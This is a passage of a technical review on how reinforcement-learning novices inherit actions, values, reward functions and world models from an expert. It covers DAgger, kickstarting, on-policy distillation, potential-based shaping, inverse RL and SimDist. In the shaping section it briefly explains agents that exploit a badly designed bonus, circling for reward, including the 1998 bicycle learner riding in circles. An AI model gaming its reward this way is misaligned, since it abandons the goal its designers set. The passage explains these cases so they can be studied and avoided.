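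Sriraman and colleagues consider a novice that has only recordings of an expert who makes random errors, but should perform as well as the expert would without them. If the expert errs with probability η at each of T steps, the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). For 100 steps, this factor is 2.8 at a 1% error rate and about 46,000 at 10%. At the 10% rate, only about one run in 38,000 is free of errors, and the novice may learn nothing about how to finish properly from a run that went wrong early. If the novice can question the same unreliable expert in states it chooses, the requirement grows at most polynomially with T.

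### Withdrawing the expert gradually

DAgger needs the expert to label data throughout training, but the novice can take full control from the second round. Other methods hand over control more slowly. In SMILe, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, the expert chooses a shrinking share of the actions. The final policy leaves out the expert and picks at random among all the policies trained along the way, including poor early ones. After 20 rounds, it still fell off the track about twice a lap in the racing game.

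Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger in Super Mario Bros. with an expert that took a smaller share of the actions each round. When that share halved each round, the novice travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, against 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round. When the share fell by a tenth each round, the expert was still taking 14% of the actions in the twentieth round, and the novice was still improving.

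*Kickstarting* fades out the pressure to imitate instead. The novice is always in control, and Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to its ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × H(expert's policy, novice's policy)

The cross-entropy H is low when the novice gives high probability to the actions the expert favours. An automatic search adjusts the weight λ during training. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, λ fell almost to zero after about 2 billion frames. The novice, which had a larger network than the expert, went on to score 56.9 against the expert's 39.7, where 100 is human performance.

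A novice that far ahead of its expert has clearly learned a lot from reward. The expert mostly gave it a head start. The novice reached a score of 30 nearly seven times as fast as the larger of the two solo baselines, but a score of 50 only 1.5 times as fast. Help from several experts, each a specialist in one task, seems to have lasted better. A novice taught this way finished 42% above an agent trained from scratch.

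In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues explicitly required the novice to eventually become independent of the expert, which they called *weaning*. Their expert had trained on Atari games for 400 million frames. The novice trained for 10 million, and the expert's influence ended at 6 million. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, a baseline that learned without the expert reached about 0.39.

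Several methods that performed well with the expert's help got worse as that help was reduced. Kickstarting declined, especially when the novice updated its values from one step of reward at a time, and a method based on recorded demonstrations also dropped sharply. Only QDagger, the researchers' combination of DAgger and Q-learning, outperformed the expert within the 10 million frames, which it did in 75% of runs. QDagger updates values from several steps of reward at once, so a reward affects the values of earlier steps sooner.

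These novices chose actions using a table-like network of values, which may explain the declines. Imitation can push the expert's action to the top of the ranking without making the values predict reward accurately. Once imitation stops, reward learning starts to correct the values and can disturb the ranking. The value bonuses on the board had a similar weakness.

In *Jump-start reinforcement learning*, the expert plays the opening of each run, and the novice takes over partway without copying the expert's actions. This lets the novice practice from situations it might not have reached alone. As the novice improves, the expert's part gets shorter. At the end, the novice has only what it learned from its own turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that the method worked poorly on Atari. Its designers had meant it for tasks with a goal to reach, where starting close to the goal is more obviously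 useful.

*FARL* (2026) includes a handover of this kind. Each run initially has a 50% chance of starting with the expert's help, and this chance falls steadily, reaching zero 80% of the way through training. For the last fifth of training, the novice starts every run from the normal beginning, as it will in the test. The expert's steps count towards the training total, which makes comparison with a baseline that learns alone fairer.

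Another method from 2026 resembles decision biasing with a fading expert. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start with a working but imperfect controller, which they call the baseline policy. At each step either this controller or the novice acts. The novice gets the turn in two cases:

- The novice's value estimate for its proposed action beats the best estimate so far in the episode by a set margin.
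- A random draw comes out in its favour. At first this is unlikely and gets less likely as the episode goes on, so the controller usually finishes the run. Between episodes the researchers raise the chance until it reaches 1.

After the handover, the controller never acts and the novice runs as a standalone network. The main comparison method, *residual* reinforcement learning, trains the novice only to correct the controller's actions, so the finished system still needs both. In the tests, the new method reached the goal more often than its competitors throughout training and after the handover, with returns as good or better. The researchers also derive a lower limit, under stated assumptions, on how often the standalone novice will succeed, and this limit allows for some loss when the controller is removed. The results support the idea that the model-free decision-biased novice on the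 board might have coped if its expert had been removed more gradually, although the tasks and learners were very different.

### On-policy distillation

Language models face the same problem as the cloned driver. During ordinary training they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that someone else wrote, but in use they continue their own. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats this training as a special case of behaviour cloning and proves a limit on how far any efficient algorithm can reduce the growth of errors when the model can't represent the source of the training text.

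In *on-policy distillation*, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, the student writes and the teacher marks. The student produces an answer y to a prompt x. At each position t, the teacher reads what the student has written so far, y_<t, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the average, over the student's own answers, of

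Σ_t KL( π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t) )

Here π_S is the student and π_T is the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)], measures how much two sets of probabilities, p and q, differ. The sum is over all possible tokens v, and the divergence is zero when p and q are identical.

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which can be expensive. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes two shortcuts. One compares only the student's k most probable tokens; *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16. The other looks only at the token the student actually wrote and treats this difference as a reward:

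log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the student gave the token it wrote a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher's probability is 90% instead, the reward is +0.6. The student gets this feedback on every token rather than one mark for the whole answer. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) presents training on the student's own text as a way to reduce compounding errors, which was also DAgger's purpose.

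The order of the two models in the KL divergence formula affects what the student keeps. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens a probability of 49.9% each and a bad one 0.2%. The reverse KL divergence is 0.70 for a student that always writes the first good token, but 1.44 for a student that gives each of the three tokens a third, although the second student has kept both good options. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes this objective as *mode-seeking* because it penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for losing some of the teacher's alternatives.

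Sriraman and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with cloning on two tasks. In the first, small models added 31 numbers and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With an accurate teacher, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as the 2024 theory would predict. The researchers then made the teacher err with probability 0.2 at each token and write only random tokens after its first error. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million queries, but a variant called NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

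The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most probable token during training, while the standard student draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A student that copied the unreliable teacher perfectly and drew at random would get through 31 steps without an error about once in a thousand attempts. But the correct token is the most probable one at each step, so a student that always picks the most probable token can avoid the teacher's errors.

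The second task was school mathematics, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. With the teacher at its normal setting, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning. The researchers then made the teacher's choices so random that it solved no problems, but one version of NAIL still learned to solve some. A student can therefore outperform the teacher whose outputs it learned from, if the teacher's errors are random enough to average out. These were small models with artificial noise. A teacher that made the same mistake every time would presumably pass it on.

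### What copied actions withstand

Removing the expert may do little harm to a copied policy, even in a long task, if the novice can represent the policy and the recordings are reliable. When the novice can't represent the policy, expert labels for the states the novice reaches help it recover from mistakes, but they help much less when a single mistake ends the run.

What a novice learns by copying actions can also carry over to some new settings. The Mario experiments used randomly generated stages, so the novice could not have succeeded by memorising one sequence of moves. It learned to respond to what was on the screen, such as a nearby gap or enemy, and these responses worked on new stages of the same kind.

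None of these experiments changed the goal or the effects of the actions after the expert was removed. A purely cloned policy has no record of rewards, so it would keep acting as before, like the copying novice at the junction. The novices in kickstarting and QDagger could adapt because they also learn from reward, but they would have to relearn wherever the expert's actions were wrong. DAgger could correct the problem only if the expert came back, knew about the change and labelled the states again.

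## Taking over the expert's values and goals

Besides actions, an expert can pass on estimates of how good each action is, or the reward function those estimates are based on. At the junction, the estimates were 9 for turning left and 3.6 for turning right, and the reward function assigned the 10 and the 4 at the ends of the arms. If the novice inherits a wrong estimate, it will gradually correct it from the rewards it collects. An inherited reward function is harder to correct, because it determines what counts as a mistake.

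### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* adds a bonus F to the ordinary reward at each step, so that a novice gets some guidance long before it reaches the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that never changes which policy is best. Each state gets a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the novice receives the discounted change in potential:

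F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The bonuses, discounted like any other reward, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the novice took. The same is true of a run that never ends, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without knowledge of how the environment works, no other kind of bonus guarantees this.

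The expert's state values are a natural choice for the potential Φ. In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that if Φ equals the true optimal values, the best achievable value under shaping is zero in every state. The novice then doesn't have to look far ahead, because only bad actions are penalized, and the penalty is immediate.

Even a perfect potential can be slow to help. If all the novice's entries start at zero, the best action's entry stays at zero when the novice tries it. That action is then tied with the untried ones, which the novice has to rule out one by one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates the effect of these starting values on a board of 25 by 25 squares. Entries that start slightly below zero work better, because the best action moves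 ahead the first time the novice tries it.

### Paying a bonus every time or writing it in once

An arbitrary bonus can mislead a novice permanently. Take a world with two squares, A and B. From A, the novice can leave for a reward of 10, which ends the run, or step to B for nothing. From B it can only step back to A. With γ at 0.9, it should leave at once. Now suppose a trainer pays a bonus of 2 for every step from A to B. Circling forever earns

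2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

This is more than the 10 for leaving, so the best policy is now to circle. Practice makes this worse, because a novice with accurate values circles more reliably than a confused one. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

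A potential-based bonus closes this loophole. Setting Φ(A) to 0 and Φ(B) to 2.22 gives a bonus of 2 for the step to B. The step back then subtracts 2.22, which is worth 2 when discounted by one step, so a full circle adds no net bonus.

The trainer could also add the 2 just once to the novice's stored value for stepping to B. The true value of that step is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the stored value becomes 10.1 and the novice steps to B. If its other stored values are correct and its learning rate is 0.1, the step lowers this value to 9.9. That is less than the 10 for leaving, so the novice leaves when it gets back to A.

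Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a general connection between shaping and starting values. One learner receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to all its entries for each state s. After a given step, the first learner changes its entry by α times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

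The second learner's entries for the next state already include Φ(s′), and its old entry includes Φ(s), so it makes the same change. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any choice rule that depends only on the differences between the actions' values therefore gives both learners the same probabilities.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the learners must have the same sequence of experiences. That criticism seems too harsh for learners that store their values in a table, because learners that choose actions with the same probabilities are equally likely to have the same experiences. The objection is stronger when a neural network stores the values, because changing one value also changes others.

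The value-shaping simulation added the bonus directly to the stored values and stopped adding it when the expert left, so in the test phase the bonus resembled an unusual set of starting values. This only loosely matches Wiewiora's theorem, because the simulation raised the value of one action, while a potential raises the values of all actions in a state equally. The bonus's effect was still temporary in principle, because nothing renewed it.

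Even a temporary error in the inherited values can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. An expert that undervalues a region could therefore keep a novice away from it for a long time, even though the novice never receives a reward that supports the low estimate.

### Using a human trainer's signal

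Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a learner should use the judgements of a person who is no longer there. The trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. A program uses these signals to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of an action. A reinforcement learner then practises with the ordinary reward and can consult Ĥ, but not the trainer.

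Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the four most successful methods on two tasks. The parameter β sets the trainer's influence. In *mountain car*, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. In *cart pole*, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both learning without the trainer and following Ĥ alone (the learned model of the trainer's reward), in total reward and in final performance.

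| Method | Use of the trainer's model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to the values, but only when choosing an action | Full success on both tasks |
| Control sharing | Takes the action Ĥ rates highest with probability β | Full success on both tasks |
| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to the values both when choosing and when learning | Full success on cart pole only, with less reward than the two methods above |
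| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to the reward | Some gains on mountain car, no significant effect on cart pole |

Methods that influenced the learner's choice of actions clearly did better than methods that influenced its learned values. According to Knox and Stone, this is because action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and leave the learner free to form accurate values from what happens. Q augmentation may also have done worse because its β stayed constant, while the influence of the other methods shrank after each episode. Reward shaping's influence also shrank, so this can't explain its poor result.

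The 2010 experiments, which used only the mountain car task, included two methods closer to inheriting values. One trained the learner's initial values to match a multiple of Ĥ, which helped a little when those values would otherwise have started low. The other turned Ĥ into a potential and had almost no effect. A potential can express only which states are better to be in, and the trainers' signals perhaps showed only which action was better in a given state.

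The starting values mattered here too. When all entries started at zero, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1, following the guidance partly undid its effect. When the learner tried the recommended action, that action's value fell, and the learner came to prefer actions it had not tried. The guided novice on the board had the same problem far from the reward. Most methods did better when the entries started at about −120.

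Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict those on the board, where the model-free novice collapsed when its choice of action had been biased but not when its values had been shaped. The novices on the board lost their expert abruptly, whereas in the 2010 study the trainer's influence on choice fell by 2% per episode, so 13% of it remained after 100 episodes and practically none after 400. This gave the learner time to build its own values while it still had help. Unlike the model-free novice on the board, it also used a method that can pass a reward back over many steps at once.

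Over the last 100 of 500 episodes, after the influence had faded, several of the combined methods still did better than solo learners, and most of these also beat solo learners that had practised for 1,000 episodes. Action guidance can evidently give a model-free learner a lasting advantage if the guidance fades slowly and the learner has enough practice.

### Inferring what the expert wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The novice can then work out its own way of obtaining that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and this set is large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same reward.

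Later methods usually assume that the expert chooses with some randomness, as the learners on the board did, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). This rules out the zero reward, since an expert with nothing to gain would choose evenly. It still leaves a large gap. If V(s) is the value of a state to such an expert and T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

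The observer can measure the expert's policy π, and may know the transition dynamics T, but does not know the value function V. Any choice of V gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. These reward functions differ from one another by potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the observer cannot identify the expert's goal from one environment.

The ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. For example, a shaped reward function can use a potential of 10 for the square just inside the left arm, 4 for the square just inside the right arm, and 0 everywhere else. It then gives a reward of 9 for going left at the junction, 3.6 for going right, and 0 at the ends of the arms. Turning back out of the left arm gives −10, and turning back out of the right arm gives −4. This function explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true rewards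 do.

If someone reverses the novice's steering, so that "left" leads into the right arm, a novice with the true reward function and a correct map would choose "right" and collect the reward of 10. A novice with the shaped function still gets 9 for choosing "left", loses 4 coming back, and gets 9 again. It does best under that function by shuttling between the junction and the right arm forever, without reaching either reward.

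### Which inferred goals survive a change

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the goal from the shaping. In their method, AIRL, one network learns to tell the expert's steps from the novice's, while the novice learns to make its steps harder to distinguish. The first network scores each step with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ × h(s′) − h(s)

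The part with h can absorb any reward shaping, and g is kept as the inferred reward. Since g depends only on the state, it cannot reward the novice simply for repeating the expert's actions. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true reward up to a constant.

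One experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant" that runs forwards. The researchers inferred a reward from an expert with a normal body, then disabled and shrank two of the front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The new ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average. A policy copied from the normal ant scored −58.8 and did not move forwards, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. The inferred reward therefore closed about half the gap between copying the policy and training on the true reward. Unlike a copied policy, it did not specify how to move, so the ant first had to learn a new way of walking.

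Restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On a simulated running robot whose body stayed the same, the state-only version scored 892, while a version whose reward could also depend on actions scored 1,840. An expert may also care about the actions themselves, for example wanting to save effort, and a state-only reward can't represent that.

Another remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an observer who can choose how the environment works can recover as much of the reward function as theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if they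 differ suitably in their dynamics (which state follows from which action) or in how the expert discounts the future.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test. Each of the two environments has its own unknown V, so with |S| states there are 2|S| unknown numbers. The formula above must give the same r for both environments, which yields a set of linear equations. These equations can never determine a constant added to the reward, but they determine everything else if their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With 20 states, this requires 39 independent equations for 40 unknowns. The constant doesn't affect the novice's choices if all runs have the same length, but it can if the novice is able to end a run early.

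At the junction, one look at an expert with reversed steering would expose the shaped reward function, because the expert would choose "right".

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which environments to see demonstrations in. It first samples each one in turn, then chooses those where demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The researchers tested this method, and a variant that chooses actively from the start, on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, then faced 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss compared with the best possible policy, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of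 environments, while in the "mixed" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

| What the novice learned from | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy copied across varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

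A novice that inferred the expert's goal from one environment could compute the best policy for that goal in each new environment, but it still did worse than a novice that copied the expert's actions. Inferring a goal is therefore not always more robust than copying. In the uniform sets, varied demonstrations helped the copying novice almost as much as the one that inferred a goal, but in the mixed sets only the active learner did clearly better than copying.

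Some of the most useful demonstrations came from mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. It wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. But demonstrations can't reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behavior in any available environment. Villin and colleagues prove that the resulting error in new environments remains however long the learner watches.

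Errors in an inferred reward also carry over into the values the novice computes from it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the demonstrations came from one version of the disease and the novice had to treat another. Inferring the reward first and then computing values gave a mean squared error of 83.4 in the state values. Solving both problems together cut this to 6.7, but the loss from the resulting treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A novice can have badly wrong values and still choose well if the errors mostly preserve the ranking of the actions.

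### When the inheritance misleads

If the rewards have changed since the expert learned, inherited values mislead the novice until its own experience corrects them, but experience may never correct an inferred reward function. If that function is the novice's only source of reward, as it was for the ant, the novice cannot learn from the new environment that its goal is out of date.

A mistaken expert causes different problems for the two kinds of learner. Knox and Stone expected human trainers to make errors, get bored and accept low standards, so they let the trainer's influence fade. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner tends to mistake such errors for preferences. If an expert avoids an open passage because it wrongly believes the passage is blocked, a learner that assumes the expert knows the layout may conclude that the expert dislikes the passage. A novice that took on this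 dislike would avoid the passage even after seeing that it is open, unlike one that had only followed the expert. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error to their guarantees, in proportion to how far the expert falls short of its best.

The expert and the novice may also want different things. If the left arm of the building holds coffee and the right arm tea, an expert that loves coffee will give "left" a high value. A novice that prefers tea but inherits this value will go the wrong way at first, but can correct this by trying both arms. If it adopts the expert's goal instead, it will fetch coffee efficiently from any starting point and have no reason to stop. The novice could also infer the expert's goal without adopting it. If it knows the expert wanted coffee, it can ignore the expert's preference for the left arm and still use what it saw of the building to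 find the tea.

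## Acquiring a model of the world from an expert

A novice that wants tea can benefit from a coffee-loving expert only if it learns something about the building. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists meanings that range from video generators to learned simulators. Here the term has the same narrow meaning as before. A novice can improve its world model by watching where the expert's moves lead, by following the expert to places where the novice learns more from its own moves, or by receiving the expert's learned model directly.

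### Watching the expert's moves

In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier worked out how a novice can learn from an expert by only watching it. The novice sees which states the expert passes through, but not which actions it chooses. If the expert tries to go north and slips east, the novice sees only the step east. The novice knows its own reward function, which may differ from the expert's, but doesn't know where its own actions lead.

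The novice has its own world model, P, but it also records P_E(s′ | s), the share of the expert's departures from s that led to s′. It then estimates the value of a state as

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max{ max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), Σ P_E(s′ | s) × V(s′) }

where the sums are over the possible next states s′. A model-based learner on its own would use only the first sum. The second is the new term, the value of doing whatever the expert does in state s. Price and Boutilier assume that the novice has all of the expert's actions and that these have the same effects for both. The expert's unknown action is then one of the novice's own, so the extra term makes no difference once the estimates are accurate. Early in training it can make a large difference, because the expert repeats one action in each state while the novice spreads its attempts over several.

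Suppose a novice knows nothing about a square, so it assumes that every action is equally likely to leave it there or move it to any of the eight surrounding squares. One neighbour has a value of 9 and the other squares have a value of 0, so the novice expects an average value of 1 from each action. If it has seen the expert move to the valuable neighbour nine times out of ten, the new term gives 8.1 before discounting. The novice now knows that the square is a good place to be, but it still has to find out which action the expert used, so it tries the one whose results so far most resemble the expert's.

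In a 25-by-25 maze whose only solution was a winding path of 133 steps, the watching novice needed about 20,000 steps to learn values that reliably led it to the goal. An otherwise identical learner working alone needed about 150,000 steps and did not reach the goal once in its first 20,000. On simpler boards, the novice's lead grew with the size of the board and shrank when actions became less reliable.

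Another experiment gave the novice and the expert different goals. The expert regularly took a shortcut lined with squares that sent any learner stepping on them back to the start. The novice and the solo learner each first found a longer, safer route to their own goal, and took about the same time to do so. The novice then learned from the expert's movements that the shortcut was passable, and almost doubled its rate of reaching the goal. Copying the expert's policy or adopting its goal would not have produced this improvement.

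The extra term can also mislead the novice where it has seen little of the expert. Price and Boutilier therefore had the novice compute two cautious estimates, one from its own experience and one from the expert's record, each the lower end of a confidence interval. The novice ignored the expert's record when its own experience gave the higher estimate. They tested this check on a board with valuable squares that looked reachable but were not. The novice consistently got stuck beside those squares without the check, but with it escaped and did only slightly worse than the solo learner.

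None of these experiments removed the expert. In an unchanged world, the novice should lose little, since it keeps its record of the expert's moves. But if a passage closes after the expert has left, the update rule lowers the estimates for the novice's own actions as its attempts fail, while the expert's term stays high because no new observations correct it. The confidence check wouldn't help, because it depends on the number of observations, not their age. Unlike the value bonuses on the board, this error would not fade with practice. A novice could avoid it by deleting the expert's record when the expert leaves and keeping only the values, which its own experience can correct.

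### Following the expert to informative places

A novice that follows the expert knows its own actions, so it can fill in its world model directly, as the novices on the board did. However, it can learn about only one place at a time, and it has to walk there.

Price and Boutilier's novice gets a weaker form of this guidance without moving. Whenever it sees the expert leave a state, it recalculates that state's value, which concentrates its computation on the parts of the world the expert visits. Price and Boutilier found that experts that acted somewhat randomly often gave broader guidance because they visited more of the world. An expert that has perfected one route may therefore be a poor guide to other areas.

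### Transferring a learned model

A novice can also start with a world model that another learner has already trained. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful such a model is and which other parts should be transferred with it. An agent first explored without a task, earning an internal reward for visiting unfamiliar situations. The researchers then copied parts of its network into a learner that had to perform tasks, without using a separate expert.

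Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, and its score favours achieving many different things over repeating easy ones. The learner that received everything scored 16.4 after a million steps, compared with 4.4 for one that started from scratch. A model-free learner that received only the parts it could use, which excluded the dynamics model, scored 8.8.

The researchers then removed parts from the full transfer one after another. Performance fell when they removed the dynamics model, and fell again without the policy prior, the network's initial estimate of which actions are worth considering. Removing the inherited reward and value estimates for the current state made no visible difference. The agent had learned these estimates while it was rewarded for novelty, so they probably had little to do with the new tasks.

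A policy prior is useful even to a learner with a good model because planning takes time. With ten possible actions there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and a planner that can examine only a few dozen needs guidance on where to start. Walker and colleagues suggest that methods that transfer only the model would benefit from transferring the policy as well. However, they did not directly test a model without its policy, because they always removed the dynamics first.

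The gains were smaller when the dynamics were unfamiliar. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, the arm stayed the same but the test tasks involved new objects. The full transfer gave only a small lead over learning from scratch, which disappeared after about 20 million of the 85 million frames. The researchers suspect that knowing how the arm moves was not enough when the learner also had to learn how the objects behaved.

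An old policy can also keep a learner from discovering that its model is wrong. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a maze where touching lava ended the run with a penalty, then made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut. Dreamer, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it, never found the shortcut. In the reverse case, where safe lava became harmful, Dreamer adapted fully. This is probably because an agent that walks on lava soon encounters the new penalty, whereas one that avoids lava gets no evidence that it has become safe. A novice that inherited both the model and the policy would have the same problem.

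### Keeping the dynamics or keeping the goal

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, transferred the dynamics and had the novice learn its own goal and policy. Their expert learned to drive in a simulator with a detailed reward for staying in lane, keeping up speed and making progress. Such a reward makes learning easier but can teach habits that only suit the training routes. The novice received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It never copied the expert's actions or values. Its world model had to minimise

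prediction loss + difference from the expert's internal states + difference from the expert's predicted next states

The researchers ran the expert's frozen network on the novice's own drives, so the novice got this guidance even in situations the expert would never have reached. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. The last solo learner used hindsight replay, which treats some of the places a learner reached as if they had been its goals.

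| Learner | Lane keeping, training routes | Lane keeping, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| Solo, same reward as the novice | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo, with hindsight replay | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Novice with the expert's dynamics | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |

The strongest result is on the training routes for overtaking, where the solo learners almost never succeeded and the novice nearly matched the expert. Khanzada and Kwon emphasise the 27-fold improvement over the expert on new overtaking routes, but the novice still failed about 94% of those runs. The method also seems fragile, since adding hindsight replay cut success to 2% or less on both tasks.

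The novice probably learned more than dynamics from the expert. The expert's network had also learned to predict the detailed reward, so its internal states probably emphasised whatever affected that reward, such as the car's position in its lane. By matching those states, the novice could learn what to pay attention to as well as what would happen next. Khanzada and Kwon give no results for a novice that copied the expert's policy or values, which would have shown whether transferring the dynamics was better.

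Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, did the reverse. Their system, SimDist, keeps what the robot learned in simulation about its goal and relearns the dynamics in the real world. A peg and a hole are the same objects in both places, and the peg should still end up in the hole, but friction and contact differ. SimDist works in four steps:

1. Train an expert in a simulator that gives it exact information about the scene.
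2. Record the expert, earlier and less skilled versions of it, and runs with random disturbances.
3. Train a network on these recordings to interpret the robot's sensors and to predict next states, rewards, the expert's values and the expert's actions.
4. Put the network on the real robot, freeze everything except the dynamics, and correct the dynamics using the robot's own experience.

The robot plans by simulating many short action sequences. It scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to the predicted value of the last state, and gives the highest-scoring sequences the most weight in choosing its next action. The robot arm plans only one second ahead, so it depends on the inherited value predictions for everything after that.

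The researchers tested SimDist on a robot arm that inserted a peg and screwed in a table leg, and on a four-legged robot that crossed a slippery slope and soft foam. After extra training on 15 to 30 minutes of real-world data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative. On the slope, this training cut the model's average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model began to predict that a foot would slip. Methods that adjusted the whole policy often got worse with training.

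The frozen values could cause problems after a bigger change, because the value of a state depends on what the robot can do from there. Standing near the edge of a platform may be fine on a dry floor and dangerous on a wet one. A better dynamics model would help the robot predict a slip within its planning horizon, but beyond that it would still rely on values learned on the dry floor. In these tests, the values evidently still ranked situations well enough. The robot also couldn't have detected a change of goal, because SimDist freezes the reward model too.

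### Learning a model only from expert data

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues also trained versions of SimDist on the same amount of data, all of it from the expert. In simulated tests, success at inserting the peg fell from 90% to 10%, and success with the table leg fell from 85% to 5%. Training on a tenth of the mixed data gave similarly poor results, 6% and 2%.

The recordings of a skilled expert contain few dropped pegs or bad angles, so the model has little data for predicting what happens after them. Behaviour cloning has a similar gap, but a planner can make the problem worse by choosing plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans of equal true value, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best prediction will on average look about 2.5 better than it is. If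 the model is accurate only for the expert's usual actions, the plans it overestimates will mostly be ones that depart from those actions.

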